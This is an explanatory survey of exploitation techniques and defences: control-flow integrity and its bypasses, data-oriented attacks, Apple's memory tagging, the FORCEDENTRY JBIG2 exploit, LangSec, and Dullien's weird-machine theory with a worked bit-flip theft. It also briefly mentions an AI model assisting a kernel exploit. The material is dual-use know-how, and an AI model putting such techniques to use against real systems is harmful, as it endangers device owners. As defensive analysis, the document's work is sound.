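An example program has four functions. `visitor` handles requests from the public and `admin` handles requests from administrators. Both call `log`, which records the request, and `admin` then calls `erase`, which deletes old records. `visitor` finds `log` through a function address stored in memory. The table shows which transitions each defence permits while the program handles a visitor's request.

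| Transition | CFI alone | Shadow stack alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `log` returns to `visitor` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `log` returns into the middle of an instruction | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `log` returns to the start of `erase` | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `log` returns to `admin`, just before the call to `erase` | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `visitor` calls `erase` instead of `log` | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

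CFI alone must let `log` return to `admin`, because that is correct when `admin` made the call. Its graph doesn't record which function called `log` this time, so an attacker can make `log` return to `admin` after `visitor` called it. The shadow stack records the caller, but it checks only returns, so an attacker who overwrites the stored function address can still make `visitor` call `erase`.

### Chains without return instructions

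Full CFI had high overhead, and by 2010 researchers had proposed several defences that had less overhead and dealt only with returns. Two raised an alarm when a program ran three consecutive fragments of five or fewer instructions, each ending in a return. Others used a shadow stack without CFI, and one compiler produced programs with no return instructions.

Checkoway, Davi and colleagues (2010), in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, got past all of these defences by replacing returns with other instructions that do the same job. On x86, the pair `pop eax; jmp eax` works like a return, except that it also overwrites the register eax. Such pairs are rare, so the attack reuses one as a "trampoline". Every fragment in the chain ends with a jump to the trampoline, which fetches the address of the next fragment and jumps there.

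The researchers tested the idea on Debian Linux and an early version of Android, which runs on ARM processors. On Debian, the standard C library had almost everything they needed, and they took one further instruction sequence from elsewhere. The sets of fragments they found on the two systems were both Turing-complete, and they built working attacks against sample programs on each. But the attacker needs a fault that redirects the program without a return, such as an overwritten function address.

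Defenders could have extended their detectors to flag frequent jumps. Checkoway and colleagues expected attackers to then switch to yet another sequence that behaves like a return, and recommended a comprehensive defence such as control-flow integrity (CFI).

### Attacks that stay on permitted paths

CFI often uses a looser graph than the one in the example, because it is hard to work out exactly where a large program may go. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) tested a loose policy on a short program with a buffer overflow. The policy let returns and indirect jumps go to any instruction that follows a call, and indirect calls go to the start of any function. This cut the permitted destinations in the program and its libraries from 1,850,580 to 19,611 and the reachable gadgets from 128,929 to 1,462, a reduction of about 99 percent in each case. Five of the remaining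 gadgets, all in the C library, were enough to make any system call.

Carlini and colleagues then asked what the strictest possible graph would achieve, one that permits a transition only if some harmless run of the program makes the same one. Nobody knows how to build such a graph, so they checked by hand that each step of their attacks also occurs in normal use. They assumed that the attacker can write anything to memory at one moment during the run.

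Without a shadow stack, an attacker who controls the inputs to a common function such as `memcpy`, which copies bytes from one place to another, can make it overwrite its own return address with a new one. CFI still requires `memcpy` to return to a point just after some call to it, but a large program has many such points.

A shadow stack prevents that, so the researchers attacked programs that have one through `printf`, the standard function for printing text. Its format string contains codes that specify what to print, and one code writes the number of characters printed so far to a chosen place in memory. The attack first prints a stored value as text, which produces one character if the value is 1 and none if it is 0. Another code then writes that count over a later character of the format string. If the count is 0, `printf` stops there, because a zero marks the end of a string. If the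 count is 1, `printf` continues and writes a number the attacker chose. This is a conditional operation inside a single permitted function, and the researchers proved that one call to `printf` can carry out any computation.

They applied these methods to six widely used programs. In the table, "full permissions" means the attacker can do anything the program is allowed to do, and "computation" means the attacker can run arbitrary computations inside the program. A "no" means the researchers found no way to do it.

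| Program | Full permissions, CFI alone | Computation, CFI and shadow stack | Full permissions, CFI and shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | No | No |
| Apache (web server) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (document viewer) | Yes | Yes | No |
| MySQL (database client) | Yes | Yes | No |

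These results depend on how much control over memory the attacker is assumed to have. With CFI in place, the Apache fault they examined did not give an attacker that much control, so CFI stopped the known attack on Apache. They could not reproduce the published faults in Xpdf and MySQL.

An attacker who can compute anything inside a program cannot always use all of its permissions. This was true of Xpdf and MySQL with a shadow stack in place. In nginx, only a master process runs the code that starts other programs, and no permitted path leads to that code from the processes that handle visitors' requests. An attacker therefore could not reach it, but could still read any file that nginx could read. CFI did almost nothing to protect smbclient, because the program's purpose is to carry out commands on a file server, and the permitted paths already covered everything its user could do there.

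### Whole functions and altered data

C++ programs group data into objects, and each object points to a table of functions that work on it. In counterfeit object-oriented programming, the attacker writes fake objects into memory and points them at tables that already exist. An ordinary loop that calls a function on every object in a list then runs the functions the attacker chose, in order. Each gadget is a whole function that runs from its beginning and returns to its caller, so the shadow stack does not block it.

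*Counterfeit Object-oriented Programming* (2015), by Schuster, Holz and four co-authors, assessed recent CFI schemes and other defences on C++ programs. Many did not model the rules of C++ objects precisely, and one general method could bypass these. A stricter graph that records which classes of object may appear at each call would leave the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

Making the graph stricter does not help against data-oriented programming, which Hu and colleagues described in 2016, because the attacker changes only data and leaves every code address alone. Suppose a server runs a loop that, for each message, adds the number at one memory location to a total at another. A memory fault lets each message change which two locations the loop uses. If location 100 holds 2 and location 200 holds 3, a message that names 100 as the total and 200 as the amount leaves 5 at location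 100. The next message can name two other locations. If the loop also handles messages that copy or compare values, the attacker can use those operations too, and the loop joins them into a sequence.

A perfect check on jumps cannot stop this because every jump is correct. The loop runs as it does for harmless messages, and each branch goes one of the two ways its programmer intended. In some cases, even a complete record of the instructions run would match that of a harmless session. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the inputs to a call that starts another program, at a point where the original program would have made that call anyway. Payer also notes in a conference talk, *New memory corruption attacks*, that data-only attacks remain possible under CFI. A rule restricting the order in which an agent uses its tools would have the same gap if it ignored the tools'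 inputs.

To catch these attacks, a defence has to check the data, for example by confirming that each write stays inside the object it is meant for. Doing this in software slows programs down. According to Carlini and colleagues, one system that adds such checks to C programs has a performance overhead of 67 percent. Hardware makers have therefore moved some of the checking into the processor.

### Protections in current hardware

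Compilers adopted CFI first. Several production compilers included it by 2016, according to Burow's survey *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016). Windows has a version called Control Flow Guard, which checks indirect branches against a set of approved functions (Trail of Bits, *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*).

Intel processors now include a hardware shadow stack. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024), a study of how well shadow stacks work, cites reports that Linux added support for Intel's shadow stack in version 6.6 in 2023 and that the C library added it in early 2024. Some programs may not use it even when the operating system supports it. Zeng and colleagues assumed that no return-address protection was active when they built ropbot, so their success rates are for programs without such protection.

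Pointer authentication, available on ARM processors, protects addresses stored in memory. The processor attaches a short cryptographic signature to an address and checks it before use, so an attacker who overwrites the address must also produce a valid signature. Apple introduced this in its A12 chip in 2018. In describing its newest protection, Apple acknowledges that small timing differences could expose a valid signature in the original version of pointer authentication.

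Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* announced that protection in 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The protection relies on memory tagging, in which the system gives each block of memory a secret tag that a program must present to read or write the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the end of one block fails, and the system can shut the program down. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which stops a program from using an old address to reach new data. Because tagging acts on memory accesses, it can stop some data-only attacks that a check on jumps would miss.

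Tagging slows a processor down, so Apple first groups memory by the type of data it holds and then uses tags to separate small blocks within a group. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. It does not stop an overflow within a single block, because the whole block has the same tag. Apple says such overflows are extremely rare.

### Evidence on the attacker's cost

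Apple's stated aim is to make attacks much more expensive for the makers of commercial spyware, whose attacks on iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop. It does not claim to have made attacks impossible. Its own team of attackers worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild earlier attacks on systems with the new protection, and they also tried newer faults that seemed most likely to survive it. They could not rebuild any of the earlier attacks, even with different faults. Apple's chart covers six of those attacks and shows where the protection stops each one.

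This is good evidence that the protection blocks many established techniques. But Apple chose the cases, ran the evaluation and reported the results itself, and it doesn't quantify how much harder attacks have become.

In 2026 the security firm Calif reported what it believes is the first public attack on the macOS kernel to succeed with the protection switched on. The attack starts from an ordinary user account on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and gains full control of the machine. It combines two faults, uses only normal system calls and changes only data. A Calif researcher found the faults on 25 April, and the team had a working attack by 1 May. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped find the faults and develop the attack. Calif is withholding the technical details until Apple fixes the faults. *Pardon MIE?* (2026), an outside analysis by ironPeak, connects the attack to an arithmetic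 error in the kernel that Apple has already fixed.

The attack shows that kernel attacks are still possible with memory tagging, and Apple never claimed otherwise. It is weaker evidence about how much effort the protection adds. Calif's attacker can already run programs on the Mac, whereas spyware usually has to break into a phone from outside. Nobody has reported how long the same team would have needed on a Mac without the protection, so the week it took could still be a large increase. The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's tools. Calif had experienced researchers and a strong AI model, and the same defence may delay attackers less as such models improve.

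## The 2021 iMessage exploit: a computer built inside an image decoder

Researchers developed Shacham's attack and the voting-machine attack as demonstrations, but in 2021 a weird machine helped infect a Saudi activist's iPhone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named the attack FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to NSO Group, a company that sells spyware to governments. The attack did its calculations using the drawing commands of an image format.

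Citizen Lab examined the phone in March 2021 and found Pegasus, NSO's spyware. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021, *FORCEDENTRY*) later re-examined a backup of the phone and found that it had received a batch of files with names ending in ".gif" just before the infection. Of these, 27 were copies of one Photoshop file that crashed part of the messaging system, and four were PDFs containing an image in the JBIG2 format. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix on 13 September. The attack had probably been in use since at least February.

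The activist did not have to open or click on anything. Beer and Groß (2021), who analysed the files at Google's Project Zero, a team that studies previously unknown security faults, trace this to a feature that made GIF animations in iMessage loop forever. To make them loop, the phone processed every attachment with a ".gif" name before showing the message. The function that did this decoded the picture and drew a new one, although its name suggested that it only copied the GIF. The library it used ignores the file's name and guesses the format from the contents, so a file with a ".gif" name could reach more than 20 image decoders, some of them old and obscure.

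In iOS 14, Apple had added BlastDoor, a sandbox (a restricted environment for risky code) that handles incoming messages. The GIF step ran outside BlastDoor, in a process called IMTranscoderAgent, which had its own sandbox.

### Logic operations in a format for scanned pages

JBIG2 is an image format from the late 1990s that compresses pages whose pixels are only black or white. Office scanners used it to make very small PDFs. A page of English repeats a few dozen letter shapes, so the scanner can store one picture of an "e" and a list of the places where it occurs. The decoder then draws that picture at each place.

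The copies are not exact, because each scanned "e" differs slightly from the next. JBIG2 can restore these differences by also storing a difference mask. Suppose one row of the shared letter is 0110, where 1 is a black pixel, and the same row of the scanned letter is 0111. The mask for that row is 0001. The decoder combines the shared row with the mask using XOR (exclusive or), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is 0111, the row of the scanned letter.

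An encoder can also spread the correction over several steps, each using AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and XNOR, the reverse of XOR, gives 1 if the bits match. Together, these operators can set, clear or flip any pixel, and a step can use pixels already on the page as one of its inputs. This design suits black-and-white images because each pixel is a single bit, so combining two pictures means doing logic on bits.

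A JBIG2 image is a series of segments, which act as drawing commands. The decoder runs them once, in order. The format has no scripting language or jump instruction, and in a decoder that works correctly, the four operators change only the picture.

### A total that wrapped round to a small number

Apple's JBIG2 decoder came from Xpdf, the open-source document viewer that Carlini and colleagues also attacked. To draw a block of text, the decoder added up the number of letter shapes it would need, reserved memory for a list of that length, and filled the list. It stored the total as a 32-bit number, which starts again from zero after about 4.3 billion.

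An 8-bit number, for example, has a maximum of 255, so adding 200 and 100 wraps round to 44 instead of giving 300. A program that makes this mistake reserves room for 44 items and then starts storing 300. NSO's file caused the same error with larger numbers, and the items that did not fit overwrote neighbouring memory, including the decoder's record of the page's size.

The decoder used the page's recorded size to check that each drawing command stayed on the page. Once the recorded size was enormous, positions far outside the image passed the check. The commands for combining pixels could then read and change other parts of the process's memory.

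The attacker still had to find the right places to change and, because addresses are randomised, had to calculate their locations while the attack was running. An attacker who breaks in through a web page can do these calculations on the victim's device in JavaScript, which browsers run. An image decoder has no scripting language, so NSO used drawing commands to build something that could calculate.

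### An adder made from drawing commands

A drawing command can work on a rectangle as small as one pixel, which makes it a logical operation on one bit. Two such operations can add two one-digit binary numbers. XOR gives the digit to write down, and AND gives the digit to carry.

| A | B | Digit (A XOR B) | Carry (A AND B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

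In binary, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. When they are added, the right column contains 0 and 1, so the digit is 1 and nothing carries. The left column contains 1 and 1, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries. The sum is 101, which is 5.

When a carry arrives from the right, as in 3 plus 3, the column needs three more operations. XOR adds the incoming carry to the digit, AND detects whether that produces another carry, and OR combines the two possible carries into one. This textbook layout uses five operations per column, or 320 to add two 64-bit numbers.

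To test whether two numbers are equal, XNOR marks each position where their bits match, and a chain of ANDs then gives 1 only if every position matched. An attack can use this comparator to recognise a known value while searching memory. Logic can also replace a choice between two actions. If *c* is the result of a test, the expression (*c* AND *a*) OR ((NOT *c*) AND *b*) equals *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. JBIG2 has no NOT, but XOR with 1 inverts a bit. Applying NOT to the result of AND gives NAND, which is enough on its own to build every other logical operation.

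Beer and Groß found that NSO's file contained more than 70,000 commands defining logical operations on bits. Together the commands formed a small computer with registers, a full 64-bit adder and a comparator. One 64-bit addition takes 320 operations, so 70,000 commands are enough for only about 220 additions, which makes the size of the file less surprising.

Beer and Groß call the format Turing-complete and the computer built in it equivalent to JavaScript in what it can compute, but this needs qualification. The decoder runs the list of commands once, without loops, so the calculation must end after a number of steps set by the list's length. A circuit of this kind can compute any function of a fixed number of bits if the attacker writes out every step, but it cannot run for as long as a problem requires. This limit hardly mattered for the attack, but it affects how to review a restricted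 format. A reviewer who looked only for a jump or a loop would have found neither in JBIG2 and might have concluded that nobody could compute much with it.

### Where the harm came from

According to Beer and Groß (2022), the computer inside the decoder served only to make IMTranscoderAgent load and evaluate an expression hidden in the image file. It did not inject machine code or use return-oriented programming.

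Apple's software uses such expressions to filter lists, for example to keep only the names that begin with "t". Until 2007 they could call only five extra functions: sum, count, min, max and average. Apple then allowed them to call functions throughout the phone's software, including those that delete files and download data, so a filter could now work as a script. NSO used its expression to delete the file that had delivered the attack, and then to get out of the sandbox.

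The sandbox let IMTranscoderAgent send requests to CommCenter, a process that provides telephone services. One kind of request could contain an object of any type, so NSO could put another expression in it. Apple had partly guarded against this by disabling expressions from other processes until the receiving code approved them. But the loading code for one type of object approved and ran any expression inside the object without examining it. CommCenter did not normally have that code in memory, so the request also included an ordinary speech-related object that made CommCenter load it.

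The expression ran inside CommCenter, where it sent the phone's model and software version to a server, then downloaded and ran the next stage. Beer and Groß could not follow the attack beyond that point.

| Part of the attack | What it gave the attacker | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped total | Access to memory outside the image | A programming error |
| Logic commands | Calculation on the phone | Normal features of JBIG2, applied to the wrong memory |
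| Filter expression | Use of the phone's own functions | A feature that Apple added in 2007 |
| Request to CommCenter | The authority of another process | Permitted objects that were unsafe together |

The logic commands were the most ingenious part of the attack, but they gave it no authority. They could reach other memory only because of the wrapped total, and they could affect the rest of the phone only because IMTranscoderAgent was allowed to contact CommCenter. If its sandbox had blocked all such requests, the adder would still have worked, but the attacker would have needed another way out of the sandbox.

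NSO's later work also suggests that the company built a computer inside an image decoder only when it had to. In 2023 it attacked iPhones through a different image format, WebP, again with an iMessage attachment. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) records that its author expected to find another weird machine built from image features and was "completely wrong".

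The sandbox escape may be the more troubling precedent for a list of approved tools. It corrupted no memory, so pointer authentication and memory tagging would not have affected it, and it did not depend on a particular operating system version. Beer and Gross find it hard to say where the features it used end and the faults begin.

### Apple's repairs

Apple changed every stage of the attack path. Apple (2021) lists an integer overflow, in which a total wraps round, in its notes for iOS 14.8, released on 13 September 2021, and says that "improved input validation" fixed it. A week later, iOS 15.0 moved GIF handling from IMTranscoderAgent into BlastDoor. For phones still on iOS 14, iOS 14.8.1 reduced the number of image formats that IMTranscoderAgent would decode. The last two changes would also block attacks through faults in the other decoders, which looping animations don't need.

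The expressions were harder to restrict. In iOS 15.1 Apple forbade operations with serious side effects, such as creating and destroying objects, and restricted the code that had approved expressions without checking them. The ban relied on a list of forbidden operations, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against this kind of rule because an omission goes unnoticed. *Apple's Predicament* (2023), a Black Hat talk, showed that attackers could bypass the new restrictions completely in iOS 16. Trellix, a security company whose researchers had started from the FORCEDENTRY sandbox escape, reported a class of related faults that might let a malicious app read a user's messages, location and photos. Beer (2023) analysed an attack, discovered in April 2023 and delivered by a malicious link, that again used an expression to escape a sandbox.

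### Language-theoretic security

A decade before FORCEDENTRY, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that defenders should stop such attacks where a program reads its input. They treat the set of inputs that a program should accept as a language with a grammar. The code that decides whether an input belongs to the language is a recogniser. Under their approach, language-theoretic security (LangSec), designers should keep the language as simple as the task allows, and the recogniser should accept or reject the whole input before any other code acts on it.

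Simple here refers to how much computation it takes to check whether a file is valid. If a file is a row of records that a program can check independently, the program needs only a fixed amount of memory. If records can contain other records to any depth, it also needs a stack. Checking becomes harder when one value determines what is valid elsewhere, as with a field that gives the length of a later part. The most complex languages can express any program, and no general procedure can decide every case for them. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) puts PDF in this last group, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript.

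The group also extended the principle of least privilege to computing power, arguing that "computational power is privilege" and that a designer should grant it as sparingly as any other. FORCEDENTRY supports a weaker claim, that spare computing power is a risk even when it is harmless by itself, and that the size of the risk depends on what else goes wrong. JBIG2's operators gave an attacker no authority while they could touch only pixels, but they became very useful once another fault let them reach the rest of memory.

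Applying LangSec would have stopped NSO's files at the start. The messaging system was supposed to receive GIFs, and a GIF recogniser would have rejected all four PDFs whatever their names. NSO would then have needed a fault in the GIF decoder or another way in. The library instead looked for any format that fitted the file. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) attributes much insecurity to misreadings of an old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept.

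If a program must accept JBIG2, the benefit is less certain. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar fault from 2002 in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The lengths of several items should have added up to the length of the message, but the total overflowed, and the program used it to reserve memory before it had rejected the message. A recogniser that first computed the total correctly and enforced a maximum would have caught both errors. But a recogniser that also kept its total in a 32-bit number would have made the same mistake, although there would have been only one place to look for it.

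Without that error, a recogniser for the full JBIG2 format would have accepted 70,000 refinement commands, since each was legal, and they would only have drawn a strange picture. A narrower format without refinement would have excluded the commands but left the overflow in place. Sassaman and colleagues accept that a correct recogniser gives attackers less to exploit but does not make a system unexploitable.

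The sandbox escape is the hardest case for LangSec. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) separates faults in processing input from faults in forwarding it. In a forwarding fault, one program passes input to another, which handles it correctly but should never have received it. NSO's request to CommCenter is close to a forwarding fault, because the expression was valid and CommCenter evaluated it properly. Bratus and colleagues give a purer example from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. An investment fund called the DAO accepted small programs as contracts, and the program that emptied its account was valid and passed every check.

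When the input language is that powerful, checking that input is valid doesn't help, so the designer has to shrink the language. An expression limited to the five functions of 2006 could not have downloaded anything. Beer and Groß ask developers to narrow the requests that cross a sandbox's boundary in the same way. Apple's developers already had to list each function that another process could call, and that list was short enough to read. But a function that accepts a general type of object also accepts every more specific type, so one entry on the list could admit thousands of kinds of object, too many for anyone to review.

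## Two versions of a password store: when safety can be proved

The attacks described so far show that people can build weird machines in software that looked safe, but not that this is always possible. Proving that an attacker can gain nothing from a fault requires an exact definition of exploiting a program. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who also publishes as Halvar Flake, proposed one and applied it to two versions of a small password store. An attacker who can change a single bit of memory can steal secrets from one version but gains almost nothing from the other.

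### From a term to a definition

The term "weird machine" goes back to a 2009 talk, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a history kept by the LangSec researcher Sergey Bratus. The talk used it for advanced attacks that work through crafted inputs, and other researchers soon extended it to other ways of influencing a target's state. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) is an early formal treatment. Proof-carrying code is a scheme for running untrusted programs safely by enforcing a contract, and the paper studies the computations that remain possible when a program's proof fails to rule them out.

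Dullien gave the general definition in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He observes that nobody can call a program faulty without knowing what a fault-free version would have done. He therefore describes the fault-free version as an intended machine, with a set of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for every input. Programmers have only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine.

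In Dullien's example, the intended machine stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If someone sends a pair with a new password, the machine stores it. If the password matches a stored one, the machine prints the stored secret and removes that pair. It prints 0 if the request contains a zero or there is no room for a new pair.

The processor that imitates this machine can be in three kinds of state. The examples below come from the version that keeps its pairs in a simple array of slots.

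| State | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | Represents a state of the intended machine | The pair (12, 500) is in the third slot and all other slots are empty |
| Transitory | Occurs partway through an intended step and always leads to a sane state, whatever input comes next | The program has written a new password but not yet the secret that goes with it |
| Weird | Any other state | Two slots contain the same password |

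Several sane states can represent the same intended state. For example, the pair (12, 500) could just as well be in the fourth slot, because the intended machine has no slots. A state with two identical passwords represents no intended state, because the intended machine never stores a password twice.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or damaged data on a disk can put a processor into a weird state. The program usually cannot detect this, so it continues to apply steps that its author designed for sane states. Dullien calls the resulting computing device a weird machine. Each input now works as an instruction whose effect depends on how the programmer happened to write the program. The attacker has to discover these effects, since nobody designed them as an instruction set.

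An exploit is a program that runs on the weird machine and breaks a security property of the intended machine. The attacker prepares a suitable sane state, moves the processor into a weird state, and then sends the inputs that make up the program. In Shacham's attack, the buffer overflow caused the weird state, and the addresses on the stack were the program. Dullien's definition of a weird machine is narrower than the usual one because it excludes formats and configuration files that can compute without any fault.

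### The theft from the linked lists

The password store is secure if an attacker can do no better than guess. Dullien states this as a game in which the attacker sends the store as many messages as they like, a defender stores a randomly chosen pair, and the attacker then sends more messages. Dullien models the attacker as a machine whose outputs are the store's inputs, and writes |*o*| for the number of those outputs. The probability that the store ever prints the defender's secret should be at most |*o*|/2³², or about one in 4.3 billion per message.

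Dullien then lets the attacker stop the program once, at any point after the defender has stored the pair, and flip one bit of their choice anywhere in memory except in the first seven cells, which serve as the processor's registers. Most real attackers can't do this much, but a program that resists such an attacker also resists weaker ones.

One version of the store uses linked lists. Each record has three cells, which hold a password, a secret and a link, the address of the next record. One list connects the records in use and another connects the free ones. To look up a password, the program follows the links through the list of records in use. When it removes a password and its secret, it puts their record at the front of the free list by writing the address of the record that was first into the link cell.

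The theft works as follows, with illustrative numbers for two of the attacker's pairs:

1. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8. The defender's pair then goes into cells 9 to 11.
2. The attacker removes the third pair and then the second, and stores two new ones in the freed cells. The pair (30, 31) goes into cells 3 to 5 and the pair (40, 41) into cells 6 to 8. The list of used records now leads from the defender's record to password 30 and then to password 40, so the link in cell 5 is 6.
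3. The attacker flips the lowest bit of cell 5, which changes 6 (binary 110) to 7 (binary 111). The program will now start reading the last record one cell too late.
4. The attacker sends 41 as a password. The program follows the links to cell 7 and treats 41 as a password, cell 8 as its secret and cell 9 as its link. The password matches, so the program prints cell 8 and returns the supposed record to the free list. To do this, it writes 12, the address of the first free record, into cell 9.
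5. Cell 9 used to contain the defender's password, which is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and the program prints the defender's secret.

| Point in the attack | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 6 | 40 | 41 | End of list | Defender's password | Defender's secret |
| After the flip | 7 | 40 | 41 | End of list | Defender's password | Defender's secret |
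| After the attacker sends 41 | 7 | 40 | 41 | End of list | 12 | Defender's secret |

These steps assume new records go at the end of the used list. The program printed in the paper adds them at the front, so the attacker would have to prepare differently.

The attacker succeeded without learning the defender's password because the program replaced it with a number the attacker could predict. Every jump in the program went where its author intended, so even perfect control-flow integrity would not have stopped the theft. The attacker's program for the weird machine consisted of two inputs, 41 and 12, with no loops or arithmetic, but it broke the store's only security property.

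### The proof for the array

The other version keeps its pairs in an array of 5,000 slots with two cells each. The program stores a new pair in the first slot whose password is zero, looks up a password by checking the slots in order, and removes a pair by setting its password to zero. No cell contains the address of another, so a flipped bit can change a password or a secret but cannot change where the program looks.

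Dullien's proof compares two attackers, one who can flip a bit and one who cannot. He argues that the second can send some extra messages and obtain every output that the first obtains. The comparison depends on what the flip changes.

| Effect of the flip | What the attacker without the flip does |
|---|---|
| Changes a known password, such as 12 to 13 | Withdraws the secret with password 12 and stores it again under 13 |
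| Changes an unknown password | Nothing, because the new password is just as hard to guess |
| Changes a secret | Withdraws it and stores the changed version if the password is known, and otherwise gains nothing |
| Turns a password into 0, which empties the slot | Withdraws the pair |
| Turns a secret into 0 | Sends a request containing zeros when the other attacker asks for that secret, because the store also prints 0 for those |
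| Makes two passwords identical | Keeps one of the two secrets under a spare password that nobody else uses |

Only the last two effects produce a weird state. Further inputs then either leave the store in the same kind of weird state or return it to a sane one. The paper's list covers flips in stored pairs, while *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, the slides of an earlier talk by Dullien (2016), also covers flips in an empty slot. If the flip makes the password non-zero, someone who sends that password gets a 0. If it makes the secret non-zero, the program still treats the slot as empty and eventually overwrites it.

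The extra messages are necessary because the program always uses the first empty slot. To put a changed pair back in its old position, the attacker without the flip may have to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and remove them afterwards. That takes 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker with the flip who sends |*o*| messages therefore succeeds no more often than an ordinary attacker who sends |*o*| + 10,000:

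P(success) ≤ (|*o*| + 10,000) / 2³²

For an attacker who sends 1,000 messages, the limit rises from about 1 in 4.3 million without the flip to about 1 in 390,000 with it. The flip may help the attacker a little, but they still have to guess.

The paper ends by claiming instead that the flip gives the attacker less than one bit of advantage, meaning that it does not double the chance of success. Dullien supposes that the attacker does better than |*o*|/2³¹, twice the ordinary limit, and tries to derive a contradiction. The contradiction requires |*o*|/2³¹ to be greater than (|*o*| + 10,000)/2³², which is true only when |*o*| is above 10,000, so the closing inequality as printed does not cover shorter attacks. The additive bound also covers these and better states what the argument establishes.

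The result also depends on several assumptions and omissions:

- The attacker flips one bit, once, and cannot touch the registers or the program's code. The proof does not cover a second flip.
- Dullien assumes that the array version is secure when nobody corrupts its memory. He also leaves readers to confirm his list of possible flips by inspecting the code.
- The security property concerns only secrecy. An attacker who flips a bit of the defender's password locks the defender out, and the proof does not count that as harm.
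- The game considers what the store prints but not how long it takes, although a scan takes longer when the matching slot is further along.
- The processor is a simplified model. The newer edition of *What are Weird Machines?* lists research from 2021 that built logic gates out of the hidden internal state of real processors, and the model has no such state.

Even with these limits, the proof is a counterexample to the view that any memory corruption lets a skilled attacker do anything. It also shows that correctness and unexploitability are different properties. A program is provably correct if no input can bring it into a weird state. It is unexploitable by a given attacker if every weird state that attacker can reach is harmless. A bug-free linked-list program would be correct but still open to theft if a hardware fault flipped the wrong bit.

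The array resists corruption, but the program may have to scan all 5,000 slots for each request. Dullien asks which other data structures can resist corruption, and how much they would slow the program down. He suspects that programs are hard to protect because of indirection, where one cell determines which other cell the program uses. A list of approved tools would have a similar indirection if one tool's output decided which file or account the next tool acts on.

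### Turing-completeness and narrow countermeasures

Researchers often show that an attack is powerful by proving it Turing-complete. Dullien calls this a misuse of the term. Anyone can write an intended machine that imitates the two-counter machine from Minsky's proof. Its users could express any computation while using the program as intended and breaking no security property. Conversely, the theft from the linked lists broke security with two inputs that could not express arbitrary computation.

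He therefore wants researchers to demonstrate that an attack violates a security property. A stronger demonstration would show that the attacker could put memory into any state, and so violate every possible property. Turing-complete computation is relevant to this stronger demonstration if it can operate on arbitrary memory. NSO's drawing commands came close to this once they could reach memory outside the picture.

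By the same reasoning, Dullien compares a defence that blocks one attack technique to a ban on one idiom in a programming language, since a programmer can usually write the same thing another way. Finding another way takes the attacker time, but perhaps only once, because different versions of a program tend to produce similar weird machines. Attackers therefore specialise in particular targets and reuse what they have built. A commentary in Communications of the ACM similarly concludes that no set of separate countermeasures is enough against attackers who reuse a system's own ways of computing, unless designers also understand how its layers interact.

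The history of return-oriented programming, in which attackers answered each narrow defence with a new technique, fits this view. But Dullien was writing in 2017, after attackers had beaten the defences he names, so the history is only a weak test of his theory. He prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, however the attacker intended to use those states. Memory tagging is closer to this kind of defence than a check on returns is.

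Dullien also explains why people so often misjudge whether a fault is exploitable. A fault gives the attacker an instruction set for a computer that nobody has programmed before, and it is hard to prove that no harmful program exists for such a computer. He mentions faults in the mail program Sendmail, the web server Apache and computer memory chips. In each case, many experts wrongly believed that attackers could not exploit the fault. A reviewer's failure to think of a harmful combination of tools is similarly weak evidence that none exists.

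### Permissions that change other permissions

Dullien could check every case because his array program is only 45 lines long. For larger systems, a reviewer would want a general procedure. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no such procedure works for every permission system. Their result concerns commands that all work as designed, without any fault or corrupted memory, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example of O'Hara, who could add himself to the list of people allowed to open a file.

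Harrison and colleagues represent permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one subject can have rights over another. In one of their examples, Sam owns two files and has given Joe a right to each:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

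Users change the table with commands. A command may first check that certain rights are present. It then carries out a fixed list of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. The command that let Joe read Data, for instance, checks that Sam owns the file and then adds "read" to Joe's cell. Commands contain no loops and cannot check that a right is absent.

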